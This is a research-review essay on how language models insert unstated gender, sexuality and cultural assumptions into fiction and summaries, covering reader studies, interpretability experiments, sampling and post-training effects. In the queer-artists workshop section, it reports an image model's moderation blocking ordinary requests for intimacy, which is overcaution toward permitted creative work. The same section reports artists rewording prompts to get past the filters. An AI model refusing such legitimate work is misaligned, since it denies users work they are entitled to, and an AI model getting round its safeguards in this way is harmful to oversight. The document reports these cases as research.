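Someone outside a culture may not be able to tell a cliché from an accurate detail. In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) therefore asked people in India to judge stories about their own region. They first showed 24 people stories by GPT-4 and sorted the complaints into seven categories. These included cultural inaccuracies, unlikely scenarios, clichés, oversimplifications, and errors of fact, language and logic.

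Some complaints were about plain mistakes. A story set in Trivandrum had a Hindu temple with a priest called Father Thomas. In another, a wedding guest wore a *mundavalya*, an ornament that only the bride and groom wear. Other complaints were about details that were possible but tiresome. One story called filter coffee a staple of every South Indian household, and a participant replied that many people there prefer tea. Another participant said of the stories overall, "I would say the writer is not from India."

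In the main study, 108 people from 71 places read 540 stories by six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each person read five stories about their own city, town or village, some in English and some in their own language, and highlighted anything that fitted one of the categories. They found at least one problem in 88% of the stories and an average of 5.4 problems per story.

The 88% includes spelling errors, grammar errors and plot holes, so it isn't the share of stories that get Indian culture wrong. Language errors were the largest category in the Indian-language stories. Cultural inaccuracies were the most common problem in the English ones, but averaged only about 0.8 per story. Some clichés may also come from the prompts. One asked for a story about a tourist who learns a family's unfamiliar traditions, which would be hard to write without explaining some of them.

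In this study, stories about small towns had about one more problem each than stories about big cities. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 3.9 problems per story and GPT-4.1 averaged 5.8. Aya, whose developers designed it to be multilingual and multicultural, did worst with 7.8. Gemini's stories also contained the most cultural details, so a model doesn't have to avoid local detail to make fewer mistakes. Readers found Gemini's stories the easiest to relate to.

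The researchers then turned the readers' corrections into quiz questions. The models answered 77% of them correctly in English and 60% in Indian languages, so they often had the knowledge to avoid the original mistakes.

### Why culture is harder to score

Software can track gender across thousands of stories by finding "he" and "she", but no similar set of words identifies culture. Culture shows in names, food, weather, manners and plots, and a single detail is rarely enough to identify it. A character called Sarah could live in Boston, Lagos or Tel Aviv. Culture is also harder to omit. A writer in English can leave out a character's gender but can hardly leave out all cultural detail, and readers might assume that a story without any was Western.

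Clichés are also hard to count as errors because many are true. Plenty of people in South India do drink filter coffee. Whether a story overuses it depends on what else is in the story and how many other stories mention it, and people from the same town can disagree. In Bhagat and colleagues' main study, each story had only one reader, so we can't tell how often a second reader would have agreed. A comparison with stories by human writers would have helped too, because a novelist from Delhi writing about a small town in Kerala might also get several complaints per story on average.

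Local readers are expensive to use and have no obvious substitute. One participant in the *Fabula* study said that even the evaluation should be done by "someone from the culture itself". The usual shortcut is to evaluate stories by nationality instead of culture, but then a story about Kolkata passes if it mentions *rangoli*, a decorative art known across India. A reader in Bhagat and colleagues' study objected that the local form has its own name, *alpana*.

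These difficulties mostly concern fiction. When BART's summary of an article called Jung Lee South Korean, anyone could see the mistake, because the article says that Lee is a French writer from Paris. It would be just as easy to check whether a summary adds a nationality that the article doesn't give. A set of texts like ProText, but with names from many countries and no stated nationalities, would show whether current models still guess where people are from.

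## Where do the added assumptions come from?

Models learn from their training text which words tend to go together, so "she" becomes more likely after "nurse". The way the software picks each word, post-training, and the task itself can strengthen that association or turn it into a claim in the output. The evidence about these four sources comes from different models and tests, so it can't show how much each contributes.

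### What the training text teaches

Each step of pretraining adjusts the model to make the word that came next in a real text more likely. If "she" follows sentences about nurses more often than "he" does, most of the adjustments made on such text make "she" more likely, even if the text never states that nurses are women.

Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, measured such links by counting which words appear close to "he" and "she" in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. Their score for a word *w* works out as

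δ(*w*) = log [*p*(*w* | she) / *p*(*w* | he)]

where *p*(*w* | she) is how often *w* appears near "she", relative to how common "she" is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "nurse" appears near 40 in every 10,000 uses of "she" and 10 in every 10,000 uses of "he". The ratio is 4, so the score is positive and the word leans female. A word that leans neither way scores 0.

The researchers then had ChatGPT write sentences around words that scored close to 0, and removed those with strongly gendered words. Each sentence had two versions, such as "We appreciate that he's here" and the same sentence with "she's". If models only repeated associations between single words and pronouns, they should give the two versions about the same probability. But across the 28 models tested, which included Llama 2 and Mistral, the two probabilities were within a factor of 1.65 of each other in only 9% to 41%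 of cases. In the example above, 22 models gave "he's" the higher probability. In a sentence about planning adventurous vacations, "she" was more likely in most models, according to AIhub's article of the same name (2024). Larger models did not give the two versions more similar probabilities, and a stricter limit on gendered words made little difference.

Belem and colleagues conclude that this may not be a simple effect of the pretraining data. Associations between single words and pronouns can't fully explain it, but the training text could still be responsible in subtler ways. The score covers only single words, so it can miss an association with a whole phrase such as "adventurous vacations". It also corrects for how common each pronoun is. If "he" is twice as common as "she" in the collection, a word with a score of 0 still appears near "he" twice as often, and a model that had learned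 the text perfectly would prefer "he". But the pronouns' overall frequency can't be the whole explanation either, because on the shortest sentences MPT 30B leaned strongly towards "she" while Mixtral leaned strongly towards "he".

*Gender Trouble in Language Models* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, tested what 16 pretrained models had learned about gender. The models ranged from GPT-2 to a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The researchers gave each model the start of sentences such as "The person who has testosterone is" and compared the probabilities of different endings. The most likely ending was always "a man" or "a woman". In some models, "genderqueer" and "genderfluid" were less likely than a typical unrelated noun such as "windscreen" or "courthouse". Larger models linked men with male sex characteristics, and women with female ones, more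 strongly than smaller models did.

These results fit the near absence of non-binary characters from generated love stories and suggest that the pattern is present before post-training. However, any rare word has a low probability in most sentences, and a larger model may have learned more accurately that most people with a prostate are men. In *Do language models have an issue with gender?*, a blog post about the study, Hafner (2025) argues that developers' attempts to fix bias are "surface-level" and leave the underlying concept of gender unchanged. That may be right, but testing it would require comparing the same models before and after such fixes.

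### Changing the gender inside a model

As a model processes a text, it represents each word as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. Researchers can overwrite some of these numbers and check whether the output changes. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues did this with OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model, in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025). They asked it for short descriptions of patients with a particular disease, without specifying a gender. For multiple sclerosis, 94% of the patients it described were women.

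The researchers gave the model the sentence "The patient is Male" and recorded its activations for the last word. They then repeated the original request, replacing the activations for the disease's name with the recorded ones. This had the most effect in one of the middle layers. When they also at least doubled the strength of the inserted activations, every patient became a man. In one description, Ms. Sarah Johnson, aged 42, became Mr. John Smith, aged 45, with much the same medical history.

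Activations from "prostate cancer" also changed the model's pronouns, although that phrase contains no gendered word. The researchers inserted these activations into work-related sentences that the model had completed with a female pronoun. For example, "The nurse was fired because she" became "The nurse was fired because he". The pronoun changed in 25 of 26 test sentences, and in the last one when they increased the strength of the activations further.

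This is the most direct evidence that a model can represent a person's gender internally before it writes a pronoun, even when the text hasn't stated the gender. It doesn't show that these activations are the only cause in normal use, because inserting them at their ordinary strength didn't change the patients' gender. Race was also harder to change, and information about it was spread over more layers, so a method that works for gender may not work as well for ethnicity.

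*Beyond Components* (2025) reports a similar result for prompts that do indicate gender. The model's raw score for the right pronoun was originally about 2.5 to 2.8 higher than for the wrong one, making the right pronoun at least 12 times as likely. After the researchers swapped and amplified the parts associated with gender, the wrong pronoun scored more than 40 higher. This shows that these parts can control the pronoun, but a change that large is far outside the model's normal range.

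### How sampling sharpens a guess

Models often exaggerate real differences between groups. Ahsan and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of the rheumatoid arthritis patients GPT-4 invented were women, compared with about 66% of real patients. One possible reason is the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's output is.

At temperature *T*, the software raises each option's probability to the power 1/*T*, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

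new *p*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

Suppose the next word is "she" with probability 0.85, a neutral word with probability 0.10 and "he" with probability 0.05. At a temperature of 0.5, the power is 2, so the software squares the three numbers to get 0.7225, 0.01 and 0.0025. Dividing each by their sum, 0.735, gives about 0.98, 0.014 and 0.003. In a thousand stories, the expected number of men falls from 50 to about three, even though the model hasn't changed.

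The table shows the same example at other temperatures.

| Temperature | "she" | Neutral | "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| 0.75 | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| 1 | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| 1.25 | 78% | 14% | 8% |

A low sampling temperature can turn a model's strong tendency into a near certainty. Hafner and colleagues point out that people who receive a single answer at such a setting will usually see only the most likely wording.

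Sampling doesn't seem to explain the shortage of female animals in the stories that Finkley and colleagues collected. They tested most models at temperatures of 0.75, 1 and 1.25 and found no significant change in the mix of pronouns. Five of the six models had a default temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The skew still appeared at that setting, so it must come mainly from the trained model.

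Temperature has much less effect when one option is already very likely. This may help explain the lack of change in the animal stories, even though "she" falls from 93% to 78% over the same range in the table. With only two options, a probability of 99% becomes 99.8% at a temperature of 0.75 and 97.5% at 1.25. Some of the animal stories were that predictable. GPT-5.1, for example, used neutral wording for 99.3% of its birds. A story's pronouns also depend on many earlier word choices, so the formula for a single word can't predict the result exactly. Finkley and colleagues also didn't test temperatures near 0, where a model always writes its most likely word and sharpening would be strongest.

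### What post-training changes

Post-training can have much the same effect as a low temperature, but it changes the model itself. Developers often have people compare pairs of answers, then train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes evidence that people tend to choose the more conventional answer even when both are equally correct. They might prefer a love story about Sarah and Marcus to an equally good but less familiar one, and training on many such choices would make the model more likely to write the familiar version.

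Suppose that training squared each option's probability and then rescaled the results to add up to 100%. The 85% for "she" would become 98%, the same as at a temperature of 0.5, but the model would now give 98% even at a temperature of 1. Real training is more complicated, but this example shows how a small preference for the familiar could lead to mode collapse.

The best evidence that post-training narrows outputs comes from Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released versions from each stage of training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) had 13 versions write 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks, including summaries and stories. They measured how much the answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. The finished chat model kept 34% of the pretrained model's variety, and a version trained to reason before answering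 kept 38%.

The versions lost variety at different stages. The reasoning version lost 62% in supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers, and its examples came from only two other models. The chat version learned from a wider range of examples and lost 38% in that stage, then another 23 percentage points when it trained on preferred answers. Versions that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, kept 93% of their variety. This suggests the choice of training examples matters at least as much as the method.

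For stories, the pretrained model's 16 answers amounted to about seven meaningfully different ones, while the finished models' answers amounted to fewer than three. The finished models used a wider vocabulary, so a reader might not notice how similar their stories were. Another model rated their stories better than the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time, so some of the lost variety may have been bad writing.

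These patterns come at least partly from pretraining. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that pretrained models already give similar answers under some prompts, and that instruction tuning reveals and amplifies the similarity. Adding deliberately implausible metaphors to the training examples didn't teach the models to use them and only reinforced patterns the models already had. The narrowing isn't inevitable, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models vary more than they should.

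Sometimes a pattern comes from a specific part of the training data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's recurring stories about a lighthouse and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Claude's post-training data could similarly explain the name Sarah in its stories about nurses, but outsiders can't check because Anthropic doesn't publish that data.

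### Does post-training change gender in particular?

A loss of variety doesn't show which gender a model will favour. If a pretrained model wrote 60% of nurses as women, mode collapse would probably push that figure up, but other training could push it down. There is less direct evidence on gender, and the findings are mixed.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) tested the small OLMo 2 1B model on CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a less stereotyped one. A score of 0.5 would mean no preference. The model's gender score was 0.65 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.66 after training on preferred answers, and 0.65 near the end of reinforcement learning. The later stages barely changed the bias, but these figures don't show the effect of supervised fine-tuning because they don't include a score from before it.

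*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) found that when the gender was given, post-training affected the variety of women's profiles less favorably than that of men's, by about 0.7 standard deviations. It found no such disadvantage when the model assumed the gender. So post-training can affect how a model writes about women without necessarily changing how many women it writes about.

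Other evidence comes from comparing finished models. Finkley and colleagues think post-training probably helps explain why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made more animals male than GPT-4o did, but they acknowledge that the two models may also differ in their pretraining data or design. Comparisons between old and new models have the same problem. Chen and colleagues suggest that the switch to mostly female characters after GPT-2 XL could have been a deliberate correction by developers or unintended.

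Two models in the study by Kazemi and colleagues make a better comparison because both build on the same underlying design. N-ATLaS is a model for Nigerian languages, and UlizaLlama3 is a Swahili model from the non-profit Jacaranda Health. When the task changed from direct questions to scripts, N-ATLaS shifted towards men by 0.75 on a scale from −2 to 2. UlizaLlama3 shifted towards women by 0.26, the only one of the eight models to do so. Its developers had trained it further on conversations that mostly involved pregnant women and new mothers.

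That is a plausible cause, but the shift towards women was only borderline significant, and the two models also differ in language and training method. A cleaner test would be to give the same story prompts to a pretrained model and its post-trained version, then count the men and women in the stories. Karouzos and colleagues' approach would work well here because the Olmo 3 versions are public.

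### Why the task matters

Even a strong association has no effect unless the output needs a pronoun or a description. A one-line summary of the social worker's note could say "Social worker visited about ramp", which needs neither. A news report in full sentences has to refer to the person repeatedly, and "the social worker" soon sounds repetitive. Humour also encourages description, because jokes about people often rely on giving them a personality, which is how Gemini came to write "the nice lady".

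The more often a text refers to a person, the more chances a model has to add a gender. Suppose a model writes a gendered pronoun in 10% of the places where one would fit (an invented figure). In a rewrite with five such places, the chance that it assigns a gender at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Once the model has written "she", it will usually keep using it. Copying more of the source leaves fewer of these chances, which is probably also why summarizers that reworded more invented more nationalities.

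The type of text a model is writing also affects which associations it uses. In the scripts Kazemi and colleagues collected, the share of men was higher than people's estimates for 19 of the 22 roles. The researchers think the models were reproducing the surplus of men in films and television. If so, a model's default gender for a job can vary with the type of text it is writing, because it learned about the job from different kinds of text.

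The wording of a test also matters. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) tested six open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 32B, on prompts about people with physical traits such as long hair or a moustache. They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it gave an explicit instruction. One version asked for the word that comes to mind, and another asked for the "gendered pronoun".

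The size of the effect was half the sum of the sizes of the changes in the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". If "he" fell from 60% to 30%, "they" rose from 10% to 40% and "she" stayed at 30%, the result would be 0.3, because 30% of the probability had moved from "he" to "they". For most of the models, the average was about 0.5. Prompts that looked more like a test of gender bias made "he" less likely and "they" more likely, while the effect on "she" varied. Only 1.5% of the continuations with singular "they" later specified a gender, so the models rarely just postponed the choice.

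Shifts in pronoun use looked larger when Gao and Kreiss counted the pronouns that models chose than when they measured each pronoun's probability. If a model picks the likelier word, a small drop in the probability of "he", from 55% to 45%, can reverse its choice. Gao and Kreiss also repeated two published bias tests with prompts that drew more attention to gender, and the scores changed significantly and sometimes reversed.

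This is a reason to trust tests like ProText and the animal stories, whose prompts don't mention gender, more than tests that ask about it directly. It also means that a model could do well on a standard bias test and still write "she" for the social worker. One possible explanation is that pronouns follow a different pattern in text about gender bias than in ordinary text, and that the models learned both patterns. This is simpler than supposing that the models know when someone is testing them, which Gao and Kreiss don't claim.

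## Do readers and writers notice the additions, and how do they respond?

People often make the same assumptions as models, so they can easily miss a model's additions. Authors have caught some in summaries of their own stories, where they knew exactly what the text said. Writers who use AI suggestions often reject those that conflict with their expectations, but they also adopt wording that makes their writing more generic.

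### What readers infer by themselves

*The male bias of a generically-intended masculine pronoun* (2021) describes an experiment by Duffy and Keir in which people read sentences such as "The babysitter found himself humming ...". Readers slowed down at pronouns that conflicted with the gender stereotype for the job, as "himself" does here. The usual explanation is that they had already assumed the babysitter was a woman.

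Reali, Esaulova and colleagues (2015), in *Role descriptions induce gender mismatch effects in eye movements during reading*, found the same effect without naming the job. In their first experiment, 31 students at the University of Sussex read about people identified only by initials, such as K. L., who installs power lines and checks the voltage. The next sentence referred to K. L. as either "he" or "she", and an eye tracker recorded how long the students looked at each part and how often they looked back. They had more trouble when the pronoun went against the stereotype. For strongly stereotyped jobs, such as blacksmith and beautician, they had difficulty both when they first saw the pronoun and when they later reread the text. A second experiment, on jobs such as lawyer and psychologist, found only the early effect. A summary that describes what someone does without using "he" or "she"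 can therefore still lead readers to assume a gender.

Readers can't easily suppress gender stereotypes. Reali and colleagues describe an experiment by Oakhill and colleagues in which people judged whether two words, such as "surgeon" and "sister", could apply to the same person. The stereotype still interfered with their judgments when the instructions encouraged them to reconsider it.

A well-known riddle has the same effect. *Breaking Away From the Male Stereotype of a Specialist* (2018) gives a version in which a father dies in a car crash and his son goes to hospital. A specialist sees the son and says, "I cannot operate on him, he is my son." Many people are baffled, although the specialist is his mother. The specialist could also be a second father, but readers will miss that answer if they assume that every couple is a man and a woman.

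According to *What Do True Gender Ratios and Stereotype Norms Really Tell Us?* (2016), readers seem to infer that a surgeon is male whether the real share of men among surgeons is "rather high or very high". In this respect, readers resemble a language model that always writes its most probable word.

### Why an expected pronoun is hard to notice

These experiments all studied human readers, and the pronouns were part of the original texts, but the results suggest why readers could miss additions by models. Readers slow down when a pronoun conflicts with their expectations, so an expected pronoun gives them no reason to stop. Someone who already pictures the social worker in the ProText note as a woman will read "graced us with her presence" without difficulty. They might miss the addition even with the original note beside it, because "her" matches what they took the note to mean.

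If Gemini had written "his presence", the same reader might well have gone back to check. The two pronouns would be equally unsupported, but readers would be more likely to report the unexpected one. If this happens often, user complaints will make models look less prone to stereotyping than they are.

An addition can do harm even if readers would have made the same guess themselves. A reader who has only guessed someone's gender can still change their mind or ask, but reading "she" in a summary gives them reason to think that the writer of the original note said the person was a woman.

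### Doctors, presidents and weddings

Writers also make default assumptions about gender. In the survey behind the animal stories, people wrote about three male animals for every female one. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2026) tested whether a phone keyboard's suggestions could change such defaults. They analyzed the writing of 414 people, who each wrote seven short stories on their phones. Each story had a fixed opening, such as "I went to the doctor yesterday. The doctor said that". The keyboard suggested up to three options for the next word to 340 of the writers and made no suggestions to the other 74.

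The suggestions came from Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. For each story, the researchers instructed it to favour a particular choice, such as a male or a female doctor. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to biased suggestions, not how biased the suggestions on ordinary keyboards are.

Baumler and Daumé report the ratio of characters who fitted the stereotype to those who didn't. The table shows these ratios as the share of characters who went against the stereotype, excluding those whose gender was unclear in the story.

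| Character | No suggestions | Suggestions that fit the stereotype | Suggestions against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female detective | 13% | 9% | 42% |
| Female president | 6% | 3% | 30% |
| Female doctor | 14% | 12% | 45% |
| Joe marries a man | 8% | 8% | 25% |
| Sherry marries a woman | 15% | 11% | 41% |

Suggestions against the stereotype had a large effect but did not produce a majority in any row. Suggestions that fitted the stereotype made no clear difference, presumably because most people would have written those characters anyway. The apparent halving for presidents is based on only three female presidents in each group.

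The researchers estimate that if a keyboard suggested male and female detectives equally often, only about 25.5% of the detectives people wrote would be women. This is the average of the two figures for suggestions in the first row. Developers therefore can't assume that a balanced model will produce balanced writing, although the share of female detectives would still be nearly double what people write without help.

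Writers rejected words that would make a character female more often than words that would make one male, by 0.44 standard deviations for presidents and 0.18 for doctors. When the story's opening said that the detective's partner was untrustworthy, writers also took longer to decide about words that made the partner a woman than about words that made the partner a man. They showed no such delay for doctors or presidents, so hesitation isn't a reliable sign that someone has noticed an unexpected gender.

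Suggestions could also lead people to specify a gender they might otherwise have left open. When the keyboard suggested words for a confident female doctor, writers described more such doctors and fewer confident doctors of unstated gender. When it suggested words for an unconfident male doctor, writers also made more doctors male but usually didn't describe them as unconfident. This is the closest the experiment comes to gendering, although the writers could see each suggested word and chose to accept it.

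In the wedding stories, the opening named one partner, Joe or Sherry, and the writer could choose the other. Judging from the ratios, about eight of the 73 stories written without suggestions had same-sex couples. People defaulted to straight couples, but apparently less often than the models Shieh and colleagues tested, which wrote other couples less than 3% of the time. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed and eight couples is a small number.

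Writers took up suggestions of a same-sex partner more readily for Sherry than for Joe. The increase for Joe was not statistically significant, and writers rejected suggestions of a male partner for him much more often than suggestions of a female partner for Sherry.

Attitudes seemed to matter more than the writer's gender, which had no significant effect. Before analyzing attitudes, the researchers excluded people who gave men and women similar ratings. Among the rest, those who said their closest friends saw women as more competent wrote more female detectives when the keyboard suggested them.

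These results apply mainly to fiction. As Baumler and Daumé point out, someone describing a real appointment is unlikely to change the doctor's gender because of a suggestion. Single words may also have less influence than whole phrases, which many email and document editors now offer.

### Autocomplete and Diwali

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to draft an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. While they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans saw suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model's instructions didn't mention a country.

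The first food GPT-4o suggested to Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Most writers ignored these suggestions. Christmas was the favourite festival of 14% of the Indians with suggestions and 12.5% of those without. Three of those with suggestions chose sushi, and none of the others did. Of the Indians with suggestions, 44% wrote about an Indian public figure, compared with 54% of those without, but with so few people this difference could easily be chance.

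The wording changed more clearly than the topics did. On a scale where 1 is the most similar, the average similarity between Indian and American essays on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. A simple program guessed the writer's country correctly 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for about 55% of the emails written with suggestions, so the program could barely tell the two groups apart.

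The researchers give examples of what Indian writers lost. One who wrote without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with their family at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps. Another, with suggestions, also mentioned lamps, but much of the essay was about "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which would fit almost any holiday. A writer without suggestions explained how to make chicken biryani in the Malabar style, with nutmeg, while one with suggestions praised its "rich flavors and spices".

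These phrases show how a model's default can enter someone's account of their own life, though they aren't strictly unstated assumptions, since none is false and the writers accepted them. A person from Kerala who sees "Christmas" can tell at once that it's the wrong festival, but "family gatherings" is true of Diwali, so they have little reason to question it. The experiment didn't ask writers whether they noticed any change in their style, so this explanation is untested.

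The evidence that Indians moved towards American style in particular is weaker than the title suggests. Suggestions made Indian essays more like unaided American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, but they also made American essays more like unaided Indian ones, by 0.12. Both groups may have moved towards GPT-4o's own style, which was perhaps closer to the American one. The statistical tests also treat every pair of essays as a separate observation, although each essay belongs to dozens of pairs, so the results are less certain than they look.

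Agarwal and colleagues also argue that the suggestions suited Indian writers less well. Indians edited or deleted at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5% of tasks, and Americans did so in 59.4%. The researchers call this difference significant, but each figure has a margin of error of more than four points, so the difference could be due to chance. Better evidence for their claim is that each accepted suggestion sped up Indians' writing less than Americans'. Indians also relied on suggestions more. GPT-4o supplied about 53% of their text, compared with 42% of the Americans' text.

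### Authors who knew what their stories said

The writer of a text is the person best able to spot additions in a summary of it. In *Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), nine experienced writers judged summaries of 25 of their own unpublished stories. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B wrote the summaries in December 2023 and January 2024, so the results describe older models.

In one story, the narrator thinks a man called Arkady "looked nice" and feels "warm in the cheeks". Claude's summary missed the attraction. The researchers say Claude assumed a straight, monogamous relationship instead of following the story. Another writer complained that a summary contained guesses based on "a hypernormative interpretive framework", meaning the model assumed everyone in the story was conventional.

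The researchers don't count how many errors were of this kind. Overall, the writers gave full marks for faithfulness to 44% of GPT-4's summaries, 30% of Claude's and 8% of Llama's. But some were delighted with the best summaries, and one said a model's analysis had gone further than their own.

Faithfulness ratings also depended heavily on who was checking. When the researchers asked Claude to rate the same summaries, it gave full marks to 85% of them, while the authors gave full marks to only 27%.

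### Queer artists and the effects of misgendering

In *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues describe a five-week workshop with 13 queer artists in the United States, including poets, painters and writers of fan fiction. The artists had free access to GPT-4 and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3, and met online each week to discuss what they had made.

Many of the artists' difficulties came from what the models would not produce. They found that the output was relentlessly positive and avoided sex. One artist tried 24 times to get an image of "intimacy", and DALL-E 3's moderation system blocked five of the attempts. The artist laid out the results over a photograph of two men kissing at a protest, leaving gaps for the blocked images so that the photograph showed through.

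Some artists changed their wording to get past the filters, or used one model's output to improve a prompt for another. Some still found the models useful. The artists noticed the models' defaults and worked around them, but unlike someone reading one summary on a phone, they had five weeks, a group to compare results with and a reason to look for the defaults.

The workshop is good evidence of how some people respond to models' assumptions, but not of how often models make them. Its participants were volunteers, and their use of the tools varied widely. One sent 713 image prompts and another sent 13. They also sent far more prompts to DALL-E 3 than messages to GPT-4, so pictures made up much of what they encountered.

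The workshop also didn't measure the effects of being misgendered. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier research which found that software that classifies people by gender harms transgender people by failing to recognize non-binary identities and by treating gender as fixed. A summary that misgenders someone could do similar harm, but a classifier's label may stay inside a system, whereas a colleague or doctor may read the wrong pronoun in a summary and repeat it. The person described may never see the summary and so have no chance to correct it.

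The effect of an added gender may also depend on whether it is correct. A woman whom a summary calls "she" may not care that the source never stated her gender, while a non-binary person called "she" may mind a great deal, even if the model could not have determined their gender. A study of the harm would therefore have to ask the people described as well as the people who read about them.

### How to find out whether readers notice

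None of these studies showed ordinary readers a summary with an added gender or nationality and measured whether they noticed it, believed it or minded it. A fairly simple experiment could test this.

The study would start with short texts that leave a person's gender open, like the note about the social worker. Each text would have three summaries, identical except that one would refer to the person in neutral wording, one with the pronoun that fits the stereotype and one with the opposite pronoun. Each participant would read one summary of each text, without seeing the text itself, and then answer several questions about it, including what the person's gender was, with "it doesn't say" as a possible answer, and how sure they were.

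The neutral version is essential because readers make their own guesses. In an invented example, 60% of people who read the neutral summary say the social worker was a woman, compared with 95% of those who read "she". The pronoun would then have changed the answers of about 35% of readers, not 95%. It might also have made the other 60% more certain.

To test whether people notice additions, the researchers would give them new summaries along with the sources and ask them to highlight anything in the summaries that isn't in the sources. If the reading-time results carry over, people should catch "he" for a social worker more often than "she". Some summaries should contain other kinds of additions, such as a wrong date, so that participants don't realize the test is about gender.

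Finally, the researchers would point out the additions and ask participants how much each one mattered. The answers would probably depend on the setting, since a wrong pronoun is less serious in a joke than in a care record. Some participants, including people whom models often misgender, should also read summaries of messages they wrote themselves. The same design would work for nationality or sexuality, using summaries that call someone French or mention a husband when the source does not.

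## Is a likely guess about gender or culture an error?

In a summary, a likely guess about gender or culture is an error even if it turns out to be right, because a summary should report only what its source contains. In other kinds of writing, whether a guess is an error depends on how likely it is and how much harm it would do if wrong. Models' guesses are often errors by this standard too, because they don't reliably match the real proportions of men and women in a job.

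### The case for guessing

People need to assume things they haven't checked to get through the day. In *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, Bolinger gives the example of someone who decides to stop for groceries on the way home. This person assumes that the shop still sells food and hasn't burned down, and considering every such possibility would waste effort. Similarly, Basu argues in *Radical Moral Encroachment* that if there is a 90% chance of rain tomorrow, it is reasonable to believe that it will rain and odd to plan a barbecue.

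Readers also depend on likely guesses to fill in what a text leaves out. Most nurses are women, so a reader who pictures a nurse as a woman will usually be right, and so will a model that writes "she". The reader would probably have made the same guess without the model. An invented date is almost certain to be wrong, so it seems unfair to call both the pronoun and the date hallucinations.

This is a good argument if the aim is to be right about the nurse. But people read a summary to find out what the source contains, and even a correct guess can mislead them about that. Suppose a patient complains that a nurse was rough, without giving the nurse's gender. Nine women and one man were on duty, and the ward manager reads only a summary that uses "she". The manager therefore rules out the man. That may be right, but nothing in the complaint justifies it.

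The manager has also counted the same evidence twice. Assuming that each of the ten nurses was equally likely to be the one in the summary, there was a 10% chance that it was the man before the manager read it. If the model writes "she" for every nurse, the word gives no information about this one, so the chance is still 10% after reading the summary, even though "she" seems to reduce it to zero.

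### When is a guess worth making?

The choice between guessing and leaving gender open is a small decision problem. Let *p* be the probability that the guess is right, *b* the benefit of a right guess and *c* the cost of a wrong one, and let leaving the matter open count as 0. On average, a guess is worth

*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

This is above zero only if

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

If a wrong guess is as bad as a right one is good, a guess is worth making when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong guess is nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 90%. The table applies the formula to three jobs, using the real share of men among American chefs and engineers and of women among housekeepers in the Basque Country.

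| Cost of a wrong guess, if a right one gains 1 | Threshold | "He" for a chef (77%) | "He" for an engineer (85%) | "She" for a housekeeper (96.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Guess | Guess | Guess |
| 5 | 83% | Leave open | Guess | Guess |
| 9 | 90% | Leave open | Leave open | Guess |
| 99 | 99% | Leave open | Leave open | Leave open |

Neutral wording can have drawbacks too. It may be stilted, and Walsh, who worked on the study of talking animals, told the University of Washington (2026) that in fiction it can make female characters disappear. If *n* measures these drawbacks, the threshold falls to (*c* − *n*) / (*b* + *c*). When *c* is 9 and *b* and *n* are both 1, the threshold is 80% instead of 90%.

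In a summary, *b*, the value of a correct guess, is the hardest number to justify. Someone who only wants to know what a note contains gains nothing from a correct guess about the social worker, so *b* is 0 and the threshold is *c*/*c*, or 100%. This is close to the rule that the source must entail everything the summary claims. People who defend likely guesses and people who insist on faithfulness can therefore agree about every probability but disagree about whether a correct guess is worth anything.

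### Who decides what a mistake costs?

Employment figures can help estimate *p*, but not *b* or *c*, which depend on a value judgment about how much a mistake matters.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists face the same problem whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide how strong it must be, based on how serious a mistake would be. Testing whether a drug contains a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient calls for much more confidence than checking a batch of belt buckles for defects.

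In 2000, the philosopher Heather Douglas developed this argument in terms of inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Douglas extended it to earlier steps in research, such as classifying ambiguous data. A summarizer makes a comparable choice about which words count as evidence of someone's gender.

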